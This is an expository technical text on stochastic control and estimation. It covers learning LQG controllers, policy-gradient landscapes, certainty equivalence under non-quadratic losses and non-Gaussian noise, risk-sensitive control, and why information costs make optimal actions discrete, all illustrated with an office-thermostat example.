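The matrix H is the curvature of the cost, which measures how quickly the cost rises as the model used to design the controller moves away from the true one. F is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one run determines the unknown parameters. The bound applies once N is large enough, if the model has the right form, the noise is Gaussian and the data are informative about every parameter. When N is large, fitting the model by maximum likelihood and then using certainty equivalence has an excess cost of twice this bound, and no other algorithm, such as a neural network fed a long history of readings, can do much better.

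Their version of Doyle's example has two state components, both unstable, and an action of unknown strength. The sensor noise variance and the penalty on effort both equal σ. As σ shrinks, the lowest possible cost approaches a constant, but the curvature H grows as 2048 σ^(−3/2) while the information F stays roughly the same. Cutting σ by a factor of 100 therefore means that the experimenter needs 1,000 times as much data for the same excess cost. Learning gets harder even though the sensor improves, because with accurate readings and a low penalty on effort, the optimal controller becomes very aggressive and leaves part of the system close to instability, where a small error in the strength of the action has large effects. The errors in the filter and the controller also reinforce each other. When the agent sees the full state, the curvature grows only as σ^(−1/2).

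Lee and colleagues concede that the example is contrived. A designer can restore robustness by treating the sensor as noisier than it is, though the controller is then slightly worse once data are plentiful. But they find similar behaviour in other systems. In one, the sensor measures the first component plus s times the second. As s grows, the curvature rises in proportion to s and the information falls as 1/s², so doubling s requires eight times as much data. Strong random probing raises the information about 950-fold but leaves this scaling unchanged. In another family, the system first moves the wrong way after each action, and the excess cost of learning grows without limit even relative to the large cost of control.

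An error in the form of the model is worse than a lack of data, because more data will not remove it. If the designer fixes one entry of the matrix B at a value that is off by ε, the excess cost is about ε² times the curvature, however long the experiment runs.

### Adjusting the controller directly

An agent can also skip the model and adjust its control rule by trial and error, moving a little each time in the direction that lowers the cost. Machine learning researchers call this a policy gradient method. With a perfect thermometer the office has one number to adjust, the gain L, and its cost is

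0.68 (1 + L²) / [1 − (0.8 − L)²]

This cost has a single lowest point, at 0.46. With several quantities the cost is not convex, but Fazel and colleagues proved that it satisfies *gradient dominance*, which means that the gap between the cost and its minimum is at most a constant times the squared length of the gradient. The gradient is therefore zero only at the optimum, and gradient descent from any stabilising gain reaches it.

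With noisy readings the rule needs a memory, and the guarantee disappears. A simple rule for the office carries one number m and has three settings to adjust:

m(t+1) = G m(t) + H y(t), u(t) = F m(t)

Suppose that F and H are both zero, so the unit is always off. Changing F alone has no effect because m is zero in the long run, and changing H alone has no effect because the occupant ignores m. Changing G has no effect either. Every slope is therefore zero, and gradient descent stops there, with a cost of 1.89. The best rule of this form, which acts on readings an hour old, has a cost of 1.44.

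Fallah, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *On the Gradient Domination of the LQG Problem*, describe two obstacles to gradient descent from the literature. The first is that the problem lacks gradient dominance, and the second, from work by Tang and colleagues, is that the set of stabilising rules can fall into two separate, nearly identical pieces. The backwards-wired room, where deviations double every hour, is an example. The occupant must act to keep it stable, so F and H cannot be zero and must have opposite signs. Flipping both signs reverses the sign of the stored memory but gives the same behaviour. Gradient descent cannot move between the two versions without passing through an unstable rule.

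Gradient descent might also never converge, even to a bad point. Sadamoto and Tanaka (2025), in *Policy Gradient Method for LQG Control via Input–Output-History Representation*, point out that when H is zero, F can grow without limit while the cost stays the same.

Both groups replace the memory with a direct rule that computes each action from a fixed number of past readings and actions. Fallah and colleagues recover gradient dominance this way and prove that gradient descent comes close to the optimum, with an error that shrinks geometrically as the history gets longer. In the office, the influence of anything before the history began is multiplied by 0.4 for each extra hour of history, which leaves about 0.0001 after ten hours. But the theorem covers only rules that weight the history as the Kalman filter does and then multiply by an adjustable gain. Every rule in the search therefore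 already contains the right estimator, and finding that estimator is the harder half of the problem.

Sadamoto and Tanaka let all the weights vary. They add a little artificial noise to keep the search from diverging, and prove that the search reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which need not be the optimum. In their experiments, the search reached the LQG controller from all 20 starting points. They leave open whether this always happens.

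*On the Optimization Landscape of Observer-based Dynamic Linear Quadratic Control* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem without noise, where the cost is totaled from a random starting state, so the first few steps matter. In this setting, the standard controller combined with the standard estimator is generally not a stationary point for gradient descent. The standard estimator is still the best one to use with the standard controller, but a small change to the controller can lower the cost. The standard pair is optimal when the initial estimation error is uncorrelated with the initial estimate. A Kalman filter ensures this, but an estimator that starts from an arbitrary guess may not, and the best design then uses the correlation. Under the long-run average cost, the starting point doesn't matter, so the controller and estimator can be designed separately.

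### What networks learn from linear Gaussian data

LQG systems are useful for checking what a neural network has learned, because their best estimator is known exactly. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with two linear layers. The first compresses a window of recent readings and actions into a few hidden numbers, and the second predicts several future readings from them. The network is trained on one long record of T steps and is not given the system's matrices, the noise levels, or the fact that a hidden state exists.

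The hidden numbers provably approach the Kalman estimate, up to an invertible change of coordinates. The gap shrinks as 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise and random Gaussian actions, a system whose state doesn't grow exponentially, and readings that eventually reflect every component of the state. The window must also lengthen in proportion to log T.

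In the office example, the first layer should learn weights of 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on for the latest readings, and 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on for the latest settings of the unit, all multiplied by the same arbitrary constant. The hidden number is a prediction of the temperature in unknown units, and its sign may be reversed. A researcher looking for the estimate inside a network has to fit the change of coordinates first.

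Prediction accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a network has found the filter. With the unit off, the Kalman filter predicts the next reading with a mean squared error of 2, half of which is thermometer noise. The best prediction from only the latest reading has an error of 2.10, and the best one from the latest three has an error of 2.002. A network could therefore fall well short of the full filter and still predict almost as well, which is a good reason to compare its hidden layer with the filter.

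Training can stall here for the same reason as in the search for a controller. If both layers are zero, changing either one alone has no effect. But Sattar and colleagues prove that every stationary point is either a global optimum or a saddle with a descent direction, so a small random perturbation is enough to restart training. The trained network is still less efficient than the Kalman filter, because it processes its whole window at every step, while the filter carries forward only one number per state component.

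The evidence is less complete for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Goel and Bartlett proved in 2024 that a transformer can approximate the Kalman filter for any given linear system. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The theorem about two-layer networks covers what training finds, but those networks have no attention mechanism or nonlinearity.

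Evidence on large language models is mixed. Sattar and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on sequences of chess moves represent the board, but also evidence that they confuse positions that have the same legal moves. Training to predict only the next move does little to make a model distinguish such positions. The two-layer network, by contrast, has to predict several readings ahead, and in a system that meets the theorem's assumptions, any two different states eventually lead to different expected readings.

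## Which results need quadratic loss and which need Gaussian noise

We can see which results need quadratic loss and which need Gaussian noise by changing one assumption at a time in a model where the occupant has unlimited memory, uncompressed readings and full knowledge of the room.

### Estimates under other losses

Suppose that the heating unit is off, the noise stays Gaussian and only the loss changes. After each reading, the room's deviation is x̂ + e, where x̂ is the Kalman estimate and e is Gaussian with variance 0.5, whatever the readings were. If the occupant reports x̂ + δ and the loss is some function ρ of the error, the expected loss is

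E[ρ(e − δ)]

This expression does not depend on the readings, so the best δ is the same number every hour, and the best report is the Kalman estimate plus a constant.

For most symmetric losses the constant is zero. The density of e is symmetric with a single peak, so if the loss never falls as the error grows, moving the report off centre only makes larger errors more likely. Absolute error, the fourth power of the error and a flat penalty for missing by more than a degree all lead to the same report. Sherman (1958), in *Non-mean-square error criteria*, noted that engineers called such losses physically meaningful but set them aside as mathematically unmanageable. For Gaussian signals, every such loss in three textbooks of the time gave the same predictor as least squares.

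Brown (1962), in *Asymmetric non-mean-square error criteria*, extended the result to losses that penalize underestimates and overestimates differently. Suppose that reporting a degree too low is three times as bad as reporting a degree too high. The best report is then the temperature that the room has a 75% chance of being below, which is x̂ + 0.48. In the first hour, when the variance is still 0.65, the best report is x̂ + 0.54.

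The best amount of bias is predictable only because the variance is. *Optimal prediction under asymmetric loss* explains that calm and turbulent periods alternate in financial markets, and that the best amount of bias changes with them. If the typical error doubled on a turbulent day, the best forecast would be 0.95 above the mean instead of 0.48. A forecaster whose errors do not average zero may therefore still be using the data well.

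The loss must also depend on nothing but the error. Suppose that mistakes matter more when the room is far from 20 degrees, so that the loss is (1 + x²) times the squared error. The best report for an estimate m is then

m (2.5 + m²) / (1.5 + m²)

An estimate of 1 leads to a report of 1.40, and an estimate of 2 to a report of 2.36, so the rule is no longer linear even though the noise is Gaussian.

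### Control under other losses

If effort is free and unlimited, the occupant can move the predicted temperature anywhere, so control is as simple as estimation. For any loss that depends only on the deviation, the best setting is −0.8x̂ plus a constant. Wang and colleagues use a similar case, in which the loss is the fourth power of the gap between the action and the ideal action, and the certainty-equivalent action is still best for the current step.

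A penalty on effort changes this. Suppose that the loss from discomfort is x⁴, the effort loss is still u² and the occupant sees the temperature exactly. With one useful decision left, the predicted deviation after the action is z = 0.8x + u, and the occupant minimises

u² + E[(z + w)⁴] = u² + z⁴ + 6qz² + 3q²

The variance q of the disturbance now multiplies z², so it affects the choice of action:

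| Deviation now | Quadratic loss, any q | Fourth power, q = 0 | Fourth power, q = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.64 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.49 | −1.96 |

With quadratic loss, the disturbance adds the same amount to the expected loss wherever the occupant steers the room. With fourth-power loss, it adds more the further the room is from 20 degrees, so the occupant steers closer to 20. The quality of the thermometer matters for the same reason, so the engineer can no longer design the controller without knowing how good the estimates are. For example, an occupant with the ordinary noisy thermometer who estimates a deviation of 1 should choose −0.69 instead of −0.64.

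Limits on the action have a similar effect even when the loss is quadratic. If the unit cannot go beyond half a notch in either direction, the best setting with one useful decision left is −0.4x for deviations up to 1.25 degrees, where it reaches the limit, and it stays there for larger deviations. Certainty equivalence still holds for this last decision because the noise adds only a constant to the expected loss, as *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) shows for constrained systems in general.

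Certainty equivalence fails one hour earlier. The cost-to-go is now 1.32x² + 0.68 within 1.25 degrees of the target, and outside that range it rises by an additional 0.32(|x| − 1.25)². A large disturbance could push the room into the steeper part, where the unit is too weak to respond fully, so the occupant should act a little harder now. For a deviation of 1 degree, the best setting is −0.455 with no disturbances, −0.462 with the usual ones and −0.475 if disturbances are typically twice as large. The differences are small because the central plant does most of the heating and cooling. For longer horizons, the 2014 paper identifies a region of states where certainty equivalence remains exact. In the office, that region shrinks to the single point of 20 degrees, because a Gaussian disturbance can be large enough to push the unit to its limit from any starting temperature.

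When the state or control must satisfy linear constraints and there are no disturbances, the optimal rule is continuous and piecewise linear. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002) gives an algorithm that computes the pieces in advance. With disturbances, the rule is smooth where the pieces would otherwise meet at a kink.

The limit matters much more in the backwards-wired room, where deviations double every hour. A unit limited to half a notch cannot stop a deviation from growing once it exceeds half a degree. Gaussian disturbances will eventually push the deviation past that point, so no rule can keep the variance bounded. If the unit has no limit, the ordinary linear rule easily keeps it bounded.

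The best rule can even be a switch between full heating and full cooling. Suppose that effort is free up to the limit and only the temperature at five o'clock matters. Václav Beneš proved that the controller should predict whether the room would end up too warm or too cold without further action, and push at full force the other way. It should cool just as hard when it predicts the room will be 0.1 degrees too warm as when it predicts 5 degrees. *On 'predicted miss' stochastic control problems* (Davis and Clark, 1979) gives another proof.

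### An agent that dislikes risk

One change to the loss leaves the rules linear. Let G be the total of x² + λu² over all the hours, and suppose that the occupant minimises

(2/θ) log E[exp(θG/2)]

For small θ this is roughly the mean of G plus θ/4 times its variance, so a positive θ describes an occupant who dislikes the risk of a very bad run. As θ goes to zero, the problem reduces to the ordinary one.

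The exponential of a quadratic, averaged over a Gaussian disturbance, is again the exponential of a quadratic. If the cost-to-go from the next hour has coefficient c, averaging over the disturbance replaces c with

c̃ = c / (1 − θqc)

The rest of the backward calculation goes through as before, with c̃ in place of c, and gives u = −Lx with L = abc̃/(λ + b²c̃). The rule is linear, but its gain now depends on the variance of the disturbances:

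| | θ = 0 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| q = 1.36 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

A risk-averse occupant responds more strongly to a deviation in rough weather, whereas an ordinary occupant responds the same way in any weather. As θq approaches 0.61, the gain approaches 0.8, which cancels the whole predicted deviation. Risk aversion has a limit because, when θq is above 0.61, the criterion becomes infinite over a long enough horizon, whatever the occupant does.

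Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, derived the linear rule and concluded that certainty equivalence fails because the gain depends on the noise. He also showed that the same rule solves a game without randomness. In the office, the fraction c̃ also results if an opponent chooses the disturbance w to maximize the loss minus a penalty of w²/(θq). With θ = 0.2, the risk-averse occupant of a room that is 2 degrees too warm acts as if the next disturbance would warm it by another 0.14 degrees.

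The same rule also describes an occupant who is indifferent to risk but distrusts the model, and therefore prepares for the worst disturbance that is still fairly plausible. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* works this out for a consumer with uncertain income, using figures estimated from postwar US data. The distrustful consumer, with a discount factor of 0.9971 per period, saves exactly as a trusting but more patient consumer with a factor of 0.9995 would. Data on saving and spending cannot separate distrust from patience, but the two imply different asset prices.

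With a noisy thermometer, the filter changes too. *Optimization of stochastic linear systems with additive measurement and process noise* (Speyer, Deyst and Jacobson, 1974) treats this problem. For θ = 0.2, the office filter gives a surprise a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.50, and the occupant then acts as if the deviation were 17% larger than the filter's estimate. The filter is still linear, but its designer has to know the cost of discomfort, so the ordinary form of separation no longer holds.

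Whittle, in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, nevertheless describes these results as modified versions of separation and certainty equivalence, and QuantEcon describes them similarly. The agent still solves a problem without noise and then inserts a single value for what it does not know, though a pessimistic one. Whether certainty equivalence still holds therefore depends partly on its definition. Van de Water and Willems, in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, treat the meaning of the term as a separate question.

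### Other kinds of noise

With quadratic loss, the occupant should still use the gain of 0.46 if the disturbances and thermometer errors are independent from hour to hour and have any distributions with finite variance. The proof by completing the square used only the mean and variance of the disturbances, and the errors of the conditional mean average zero under any distribution.

As in the Gaussian case, no action changes the size of the errors, because the occupant knows every past setting of the unit and can subtract its effect from the readings. Witsenhausen's caretaker has forgotten the morning's action and so cannot do this. For the occupant, non-Gaussian noise therefore affects only the estimate.

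In continuous time the argument needs more care, because the action and the readings influence each other without delay. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, note that early proofs often took for granted that the error does not depend on the control rule. They prove the separation principle for noise that can jump, as long as its expected future change is always zero and the feedback loop has exactly one solution for every course of the noise. In one of their examples, a hidden quantity jumps up or down by 1 at a random moment, and the controller must bring it back towards zero. The control gain is the usual one, but the filter consists of three linked nonlinear equations. Georgiou and Lindquist could not verify that this loop meets their condition, but they conjecture that a weaker one is enough.

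A smaller example shows how the estimate becomes nonlinear. Suppose that the deviation is either +1 or −1, with equal chances, and the thermometer has Gaussian noise of variance 1. A reading y is e^(2y) times as likely if the deviation is +1 as if it is −1, so the mean given the reading is

(e^y − e^(−y)) / (e^y + e^(−y)) = tanh(y)

The best linear rule is y/2, since the deviation and the noise both have variance 1. Its mean squared error is 0.50, compared with 0.45 for tanh(y). After a reading of 3, the linear rule gives an estimate of 1.5, a value the deviation can never have, while tanh(3) is 0.995. Unlike in the Gaussian case, the remaining variance depends on the reading. It is still 1 after a reading of 0 but falls to 0.07 after a reading of 2. With one useful decision left, the occupant should set the unit to −0.4 tanh(y), which is linear in the estimate but not in the reading.

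The Kalman filter would use the linear rule y/2. The mean squared error of a linear rule depends only on variances and covariances, so it is the same as if all the noise were Gaussian. The Kalman filter is therefore the best linear rule for any noise with the given variances, and its error variance in the office is always 0.5. The best nonlinear filter does at least as well, so Gaussian noise is the hardest kind to filter for given variances. Similarly, an occupant who uses the Kalman filter and the gain of 0.46 has an average loss of 1.18 whatever the shape of the noise, and no better filter could bring it below 0.93, the loss with perfect sight.

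The gain from a nonlinear filter depends on the noise distribution. Suppose the deviation is Gaussian with variance 1, and the thermometer's error has variance 0.1 nine times in ten and 9.1 the rest of the time. The overall error variance is 1, so the best linear rule is again y/2, with a mean squared error of 0.50. The best nonlinear rule has a mean squared error of only 0.28. Compared with the linear rule, it raises the estimate from 1 to 1.56 for a reading of 2 but lowers it from 2 to 0.53 for a reading of 4, because such an extreme reading probably contains a large error.

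If the dynamics are also nonlinear, acting on the estimate is generally no longer optimal. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on how much such a policy can lose. The analysis allows any estimate of the state, not only the conditional mean.

### Linear estimates that prove little

An observer cannot infer that the state and noise are Gaussian from seeing an agent halve every reading. Suppose that the state x and the noise v are independent and have the same distribution, which can have any shape as long as its mean is finite. Swapping x and v leaves the reading y = x + v unchanged, so E[x | y] = E[v | y]. The two expectations must add up to y, so each is y/2. For example, if x and v are both coin flips worth +1 or −1, the reading is −2, 0 or 2, and the best estimates of x are −1, 0 and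 1.

Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose (2011) prove the converse for squared error in *On Conditions for Linearity of Optimal Estimation*. When the state and the noise have equal variances, the best estimate is linear only if their distributions are identical. The settled filter in the office has a variance of 1 before each reading and a noise variance of 1, so we can infer little about the shape of either distribution from a weight of one half on a single surprise.

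The best estimate can also be linear at other ratios of state variance to noise variance, even when the noise isn't Gaussian. If the state is the sum of two independent copies of the noise, the best estimate is 2y/3 for any noise distribution. The same construction works whenever the state's variance is a whole multiple of the noise variance. For noise spread evenly over an interval, such as rounding error, the best estimate is nonlinear at every other ratio, whatever the state's distribution.

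Testing at two noise levels removes the ambiguity. Let ψ(ω) be the logarithm of E[exp(iωv)], a function that fully determines the distribution of the noise. Akyol and colleagues show that the best estimate is linear exactly when the corresponding function for the state is γψ(ω), where γ is the state's variance divided by the noise variance. Now shrink the noise by a factor α. Its function becomes ψ(αω) and the ratio becomes γ/α². If the best estimate is linear at both levels, then γψ(ω) = (γ/α²)ψ(αω), or

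ψ(αω) = α²ψ(ω)

Applying this repeatedly relates ψ at any ω to its values near zero. Near zero, any noise with mean zero and variance r has ψ(ω) ≈ −rω²/2, so ψ(ω) = −rω²/2 everywhere, which means the noise is Gaussian. The state is then Gaussian too. Earlier theorems had required linearity at every noise level. The variance must be finite, because some distributions with infinite variance also give linear estimates at every noise level.

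When the noise is very large or very small, a nearly linear best estimate is also weak evidence that the state and noise are both Gaussian. With very noisy Gaussian readings, the best estimate is nearly linear for any state. In the ±1 example with a noise variance of 100, it is tanh(y/100), which is almost a straight line over the range of likely readings. With a Gaussian state and very little noise, the best estimate is nearly linear for any kind of noise. Akyol and colleagues computed it for a Gaussian state and uniformly distributed noise. It was practically a straight line when the state had ten times the variance of the noise, and strongly curved when the state had a tenth of the variance of the noise.

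If the noise is known to be Gaussian, then under squared error a linear best estimate at one noise level implies that the state is Gaussian. Under absolute error, the best estimate is the conditional median instead of the conditional mean, so the usual proof no longer applies. Barnes, Dytso, Liu and Poor proved in *L^1 Estimation* (2023) that the conclusion still holds for absolute error and for every power of the error between 1 and 2. It fails for powers above 2, because infinitely many state distributions then give a linear best estimate.

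One such family is easy to construct for the fourth power. Give the noise variance 1, and let the state's density be a bell curve of variance 1 multiplied by

1 + β[cos(√6 x) − 0.05]

with β anywhere from 0 to 0.95 (0.05 is a rounded value of e^(−3)). The density then has ripples. Under the fourth power, the best estimate is the one at which the cubed errors average zero, and ripples of this particular width leave that average at zero when the estimate is y/2. So the best estimate is y/2 for every β. Under squared error the ripples do matter. With β = 0.5, a reading of 1 calls for an estimate of 0.37 instead of 0.5.

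The same construction contradicts Akyol and colleagues' extension of their equal-variance theorem to the fourth and higher even powers. Adding suitable ripples to a bell curve of variance 1.1 gives a state with variance 1, equal to that of the noise. The best estimate under the fourth power is then linear, 0.52y, although the state and the noise have different distributions. Their proof for higher powers correctly shows that identical distributions give a linear estimate, but it doesn't check the converse.

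Real estimates are never exactly linear, so an observer also needs to know whether a nearly linear estimate implies a nearly Gaussian state. *Functional uniqueness and stability of Gaussian priors in optimal L1 estimation* (Barnes and Dytso, 2025) proves that it does when the noise is Gaussian. For squared error, the paper also gives explicit rates that bound how far the state's distribution can be from a Gaussian for a given departure from linearity.

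### Assumptions and results

The table is for an agent that knows the dynamics, forgets nothing and has no limit on its information.

| Loss | Noise | Best estimate | Best control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Gaussian | Kalman estimate | Linear, with a gain that does not depend on the noise |
| Any function of the error alone | Gaussian | Kalman estimate plus a constant | Linear plus a constant if effort is free, otherwise usually nonlinear |
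| Quadratic, with a limit on the action | Gaussian | Kalman estimate | Nonlinear, and dependent on the noise |
| Exponential of a quadratic | Gaussian | Linear, but dependent on the cost | Linear, with a gain that depends on the noise |
| Quadratic | Any, with finite variance | Conditional mean, usually nonlinear; the Kalman filter is the best linear rule | The same gain as in the Gaussian case, applied to the conditional mean |

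## Why limited information can make optimal behaviour discrete

With a Gaussian target and quadratic loss, an agent with limited information makes noisier reports, but its reports can still take any value. For many other targets, the optimal agent uses only a few distinct actions, even though the target varies continuously and the loss is smooth. For example, an occupant who can report any temperature may do best by always reporting one of the same two temperatures.

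### Paying for each nat

Suppose that the occupant reports the room's deviation x and can find out as much about it as they like, at a price of κ per nat. The deviation has a density g(x), which need not be Gaussian. The report, or action, is m, and the occupant minimises

E[(x − m)²] + κ I(x; m)

The occupant chooses f(m|x), the probability of each action at each temperature. The mutual information is the average of log[f(m|x)/p(m)], where p(m) is the overall frequency of action m. Any other reference distribution in place of p would make this average larger, so the occupant can choose f and p separately without changing the answer. For a given p, the best probabilities are

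f(m|x) = p(m) exp(−(x − m)²/κ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the total of the numerator over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The occupant favours actions that are close to x and actions that are frequent anyway. The cheaper the information, the more closeness counts.

With these probabilities, the total loss is −κ E[log Z(x)], and only p remains to be chosen. Suppose that the occupant shifts a small share ε of all probability to one action m. The loss then falls by κε(W(m) − 1), where

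W(m) = E[ exp(−(x − m)²/κ) / Z(x) ]

At the best p, no shift of probability helps, so W(m) is at most 1 for every possible action and exactly 1 for every action in use. These conditions are also sufficient, because E[log Z(x)] is concave in p. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) proves them for any set of actions, including a continuous one, and interprets log W(m) as the marginal gain from using action m more often. To solve the problem on a computer, one can start from any spread-out p and repeatedly multiply p(m) by W(m). The probabilities of actions with small W(m) then shrink toward zero.

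Now suppose that W(m) = 1 for every m. W is the function g(x)/Z(x) blurred by a bell curve, and only a constant function turns into a constant when blurred this way. So g(x) is proportional to Z(x), which is itself the action distribution blurred by the same bell curve. The target distribution must therefore equal the action distribution plus independent Gaussian noise of variance κ/2:

x = m + e

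For a different loss, the density of e is proportional to exp(−loss/κ), so the loss determines its shape and κ determines its width.

For a Gaussian target of variance 1, the actions must be Gaussian with variance 1 − κ/2:

| Price per nat | Error | Bits bought | Variance of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.0625 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

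The errors and bits match the Gaussian rate-distortion function. At a price of 2, the blur is as wide as the target, so the occupant acquires no information and always reports 20 degrees.

Hashimzade (2018) argues in *On the solution of the variational optimisation in the rational inattention framework* that no solution exists for quadratic loss. The derivation leaves out the normalising factor Z(x), which is needed for the probabilities to add up to 1 at every temperature. With Z(x) included, the Gaussian solution satisfies every condition.

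### A target with limits

The Gaussian target is special because removing Gaussian blur from it leaves another Gaussian. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, study cases where this fails. Their first proposition is that the best agent uses finitely many actions if the target has a highest and lowest possible value, the loss never falls as the error grows, and exp(−loss/κ) is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point.

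The proof has two steps. First, no action lies outside the target's range, because moving it to the nearest end of the range would reduce the loss without adding information. Second, suppose the agent used infinitely many actions. Because the range is bounded, these actions would accumulate around some point. W equals 1 at each of them, and an analytic function that equals 1 at all these points equals 1 everywhere. But W is close to zero for an action far outside the range, because that action is far from every possible target. The agent must therefore use only finitely many actions.

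Suppose the room is equally likely to be at any temperature from one degree too cold to one degree too warm, and each nat of information adds 0.5 to the occupant's loss. Solving the conditions numerically gives exactly two actions, reports of −0.34 and +0.34. The occupant chooses between them partly at random. When the room is half a degree too warm, the occupant reports +0.34 four times out of five and −0.34 otherwise. The occupant obtains 0.29 bits and has a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.33 without information. If each nat adds two thirds or more to the loss, the occupant always reports 0.

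Cutting off the tails of a Gaussian is enough to make the best actions discrete. Matějka and Sims truncated a Gaussian target at three standard deviations, which removes about 0.3% of the probability. An agent that acquired 0.48 bits used three actions, and one that acquired 0.56 bits used five. With the full Gaussian and the same penalties per bit, the actions would have covered a continuous range. Matějka and Sims also found three and five actions for a uniform target with a loss of |error|^1.1, which is too sharp at zero for the proposition to apply. In all these computations they approximated the target by 201 evenly spaced values, and they checked that allowing more actions did not change any solution.

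Saint-Paul (2010), in *A "quantum" approach to rational inattention*, objects to the random choice between actions because, if the occupant can see the temperature perfectly, the model does not count the information needed to produce the randomness. Saint-Paul therefore allows only rules without randomness, which divide the temperatures into intervals and assign one action to each. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the action, so it is finite if there are finitely many actions. For a uniform target and a whole number of bits k, the best rule has 2^k equal intervals. If k is not whole, all the intervals are equal except one longer one.

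Ruling out randomness can raise the error considerably. With the 0.29 bits of the previous example, the best deterministic rule gives one report in the coldest 5% of cases and another in the remaining 95%. Its error is 0.28, compared with 0.21 for the best randomised rule. Both agents use only two actions, but only the randomised one reaches the optimum under mutual information.

### When the blur cannot be undone

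Matějka and Sims's second proposition covers unbounded targets and uses a test of whether the blur can be removed. The characteristic function of a distribution is E[exp(iωx)]. Adding independent noise to a variable multiplies their characteristic functions, so one can try to undo the blur by dividing the target's characteristic function by the blur's. If the result is the characteristic function of a probability distribution, that distribution is the best distribution of actions. If not, the best actions form a discrete set, meaning that they never crowd together around a point.

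The proof uses the same idea as before. If the actions in use crowded together, W would equal 1 everywhere, so the target would have to be a blurred version of the action distribution. The proposition assumes that the target's density and exp(−loss/κ) are analytic, and that exp(−loss/κ) has a finite integral and falls on both sides of zero.

The Cauchy distribution has a bell-shaped density with such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. Its characteristic function is exp(−|ω|), and that of the blur is exp(−κω²/4), so dividing gives

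exp(κω²/4 − |ω|)

This grows without limit as ω increases, whereas a characteristic function never exceeds 1 in absolute value. With quadratic loss, the best actions are therefore discrete at every price of information. Any finite set of actions would leave an infinite expected loss, so there are infinitely many actions, with gaps between them.

This agent learns something about the target however heavily the model penalises information. Suppose it learns only which 200-degree-wide interval contains the target. For a standard Cauchy target, the middle interval contains 99.4% of the probability, so the signal carries very little information, yet the error can never exceed 200 degrees. The optimal agent behaves similarly, almost always taking the central action and responding only to rare extremes. The model has no penalty for changing the action, though an observer might infer one from this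 behaviour.

Whether the best actions are discrete depends on the combination of the target's distribution and the loss. Matějka and Sims show that if the loss is log(γ + error²) and information is penalised at exactly 1 per nat, the blur is also a Cauchy distribution. The best actions are then continuous, provided that the blur is narrower than the target's distribution.

When the target comes from a mixture of two Gaussians, the optimal solution can be continuous or discrete, depending on the penalty on information. Suppose the target is equally likely to come from a Gaussian centred on −1 or one centred on +1, each with variance 1. With a penalty of 2 per nat, the blur also has variance 1, so removing it leaves exactly two points, −1 and +1.

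| Price per nat | Best actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any value, from two Gaussians centred on ±1 with variance 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 and +1 |
| 3 | −0.75 and +0.75 |
| 4 or more | 0 |

When the penalty on information is small, the agent adjusts its action finely within each half of the mixture. At a penalty of 2, it learns only whether the target is high or low. Above 2, it learns this less reliably, and its two actions move towards the middle until they merge.

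### Earlier and broader results

Information theorists had found the same effect decades earlier, while studying how to compress a signal. S. L. Fix showed in 1978 that the best way to compress a bounded source under squared error uses finitely many reconstruction values. *On Grünbaum's problem for symmetric configurations* (2026) restates Fix's conditions, which are the same as those for W. They say that the best values lie in the finite set of points where a certain function reaches its maximum of 1. Kenneth Rose showed in 1994 that if the values fill an interval, the source must have the distribution of those values plus Gaussian noise. The lecture notes *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) retrace this argument.

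Mao, Gray and Linder (2010), in *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources*, state Rose's result in terms of the *Shannon lower bound*, the number of bits one gets by assuming that the error can be Gaussian and independent of the reconstruction. The best reconstruction values have a continuous distribution only when that bound is exact. They also recall that an optimal distribution exists for squared error whenever the source has finite variance. Zou, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Theory with Lower Semi-continuous Distortion on Noncompact Alphabets*, prove that one exists on unbounded spaces for bounded losses and for losses that grow without limit.

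In *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019) extend the argument from tracking to general decisions under a limit on mutual information. They conclude that discrete actions are "very likely to emerge" where the agent would vary its action continuously without the limit. One application is an investor dividing a portfolio. Because the agent uses only a few actions, it often repeats the same one when it faces the same decision again. They warn that attributing this persistence to a cost of changing the action would lead an economist to mistaken conclusions.

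According to *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets*, a related result holds for finite menus, where an agent whose objective penalizes mutual information will typically have many options it never chooses.

When the target has several components, the best actions need not be isolated points. An analytic function of two variables can equal 1 along a curve without being 1 everywhere, so the proof rules out only actions that fill an area. *Uniform Distribution on (n−1)-Sphere* (2024) shows that if the target is equally likely to be anywhere on a sphere, the best actions are spread evenly over a smaller sphere. For example, with a target on a circle of radius 1 and a penalty of 0.5 per nat of information, the best actions are spread evenly around a circle of radius 0.83.

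### Is mutual information the right measure?

All these results depend on measuring information by mutual information. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, question that choice. The theorems that justify it are about designing communication links and may not apply to attention. Under mutual information, two temperatures a hundredth of a degree apart are as hard to distinguish as two 20 degrees apart, if all are equally likely beforehand.

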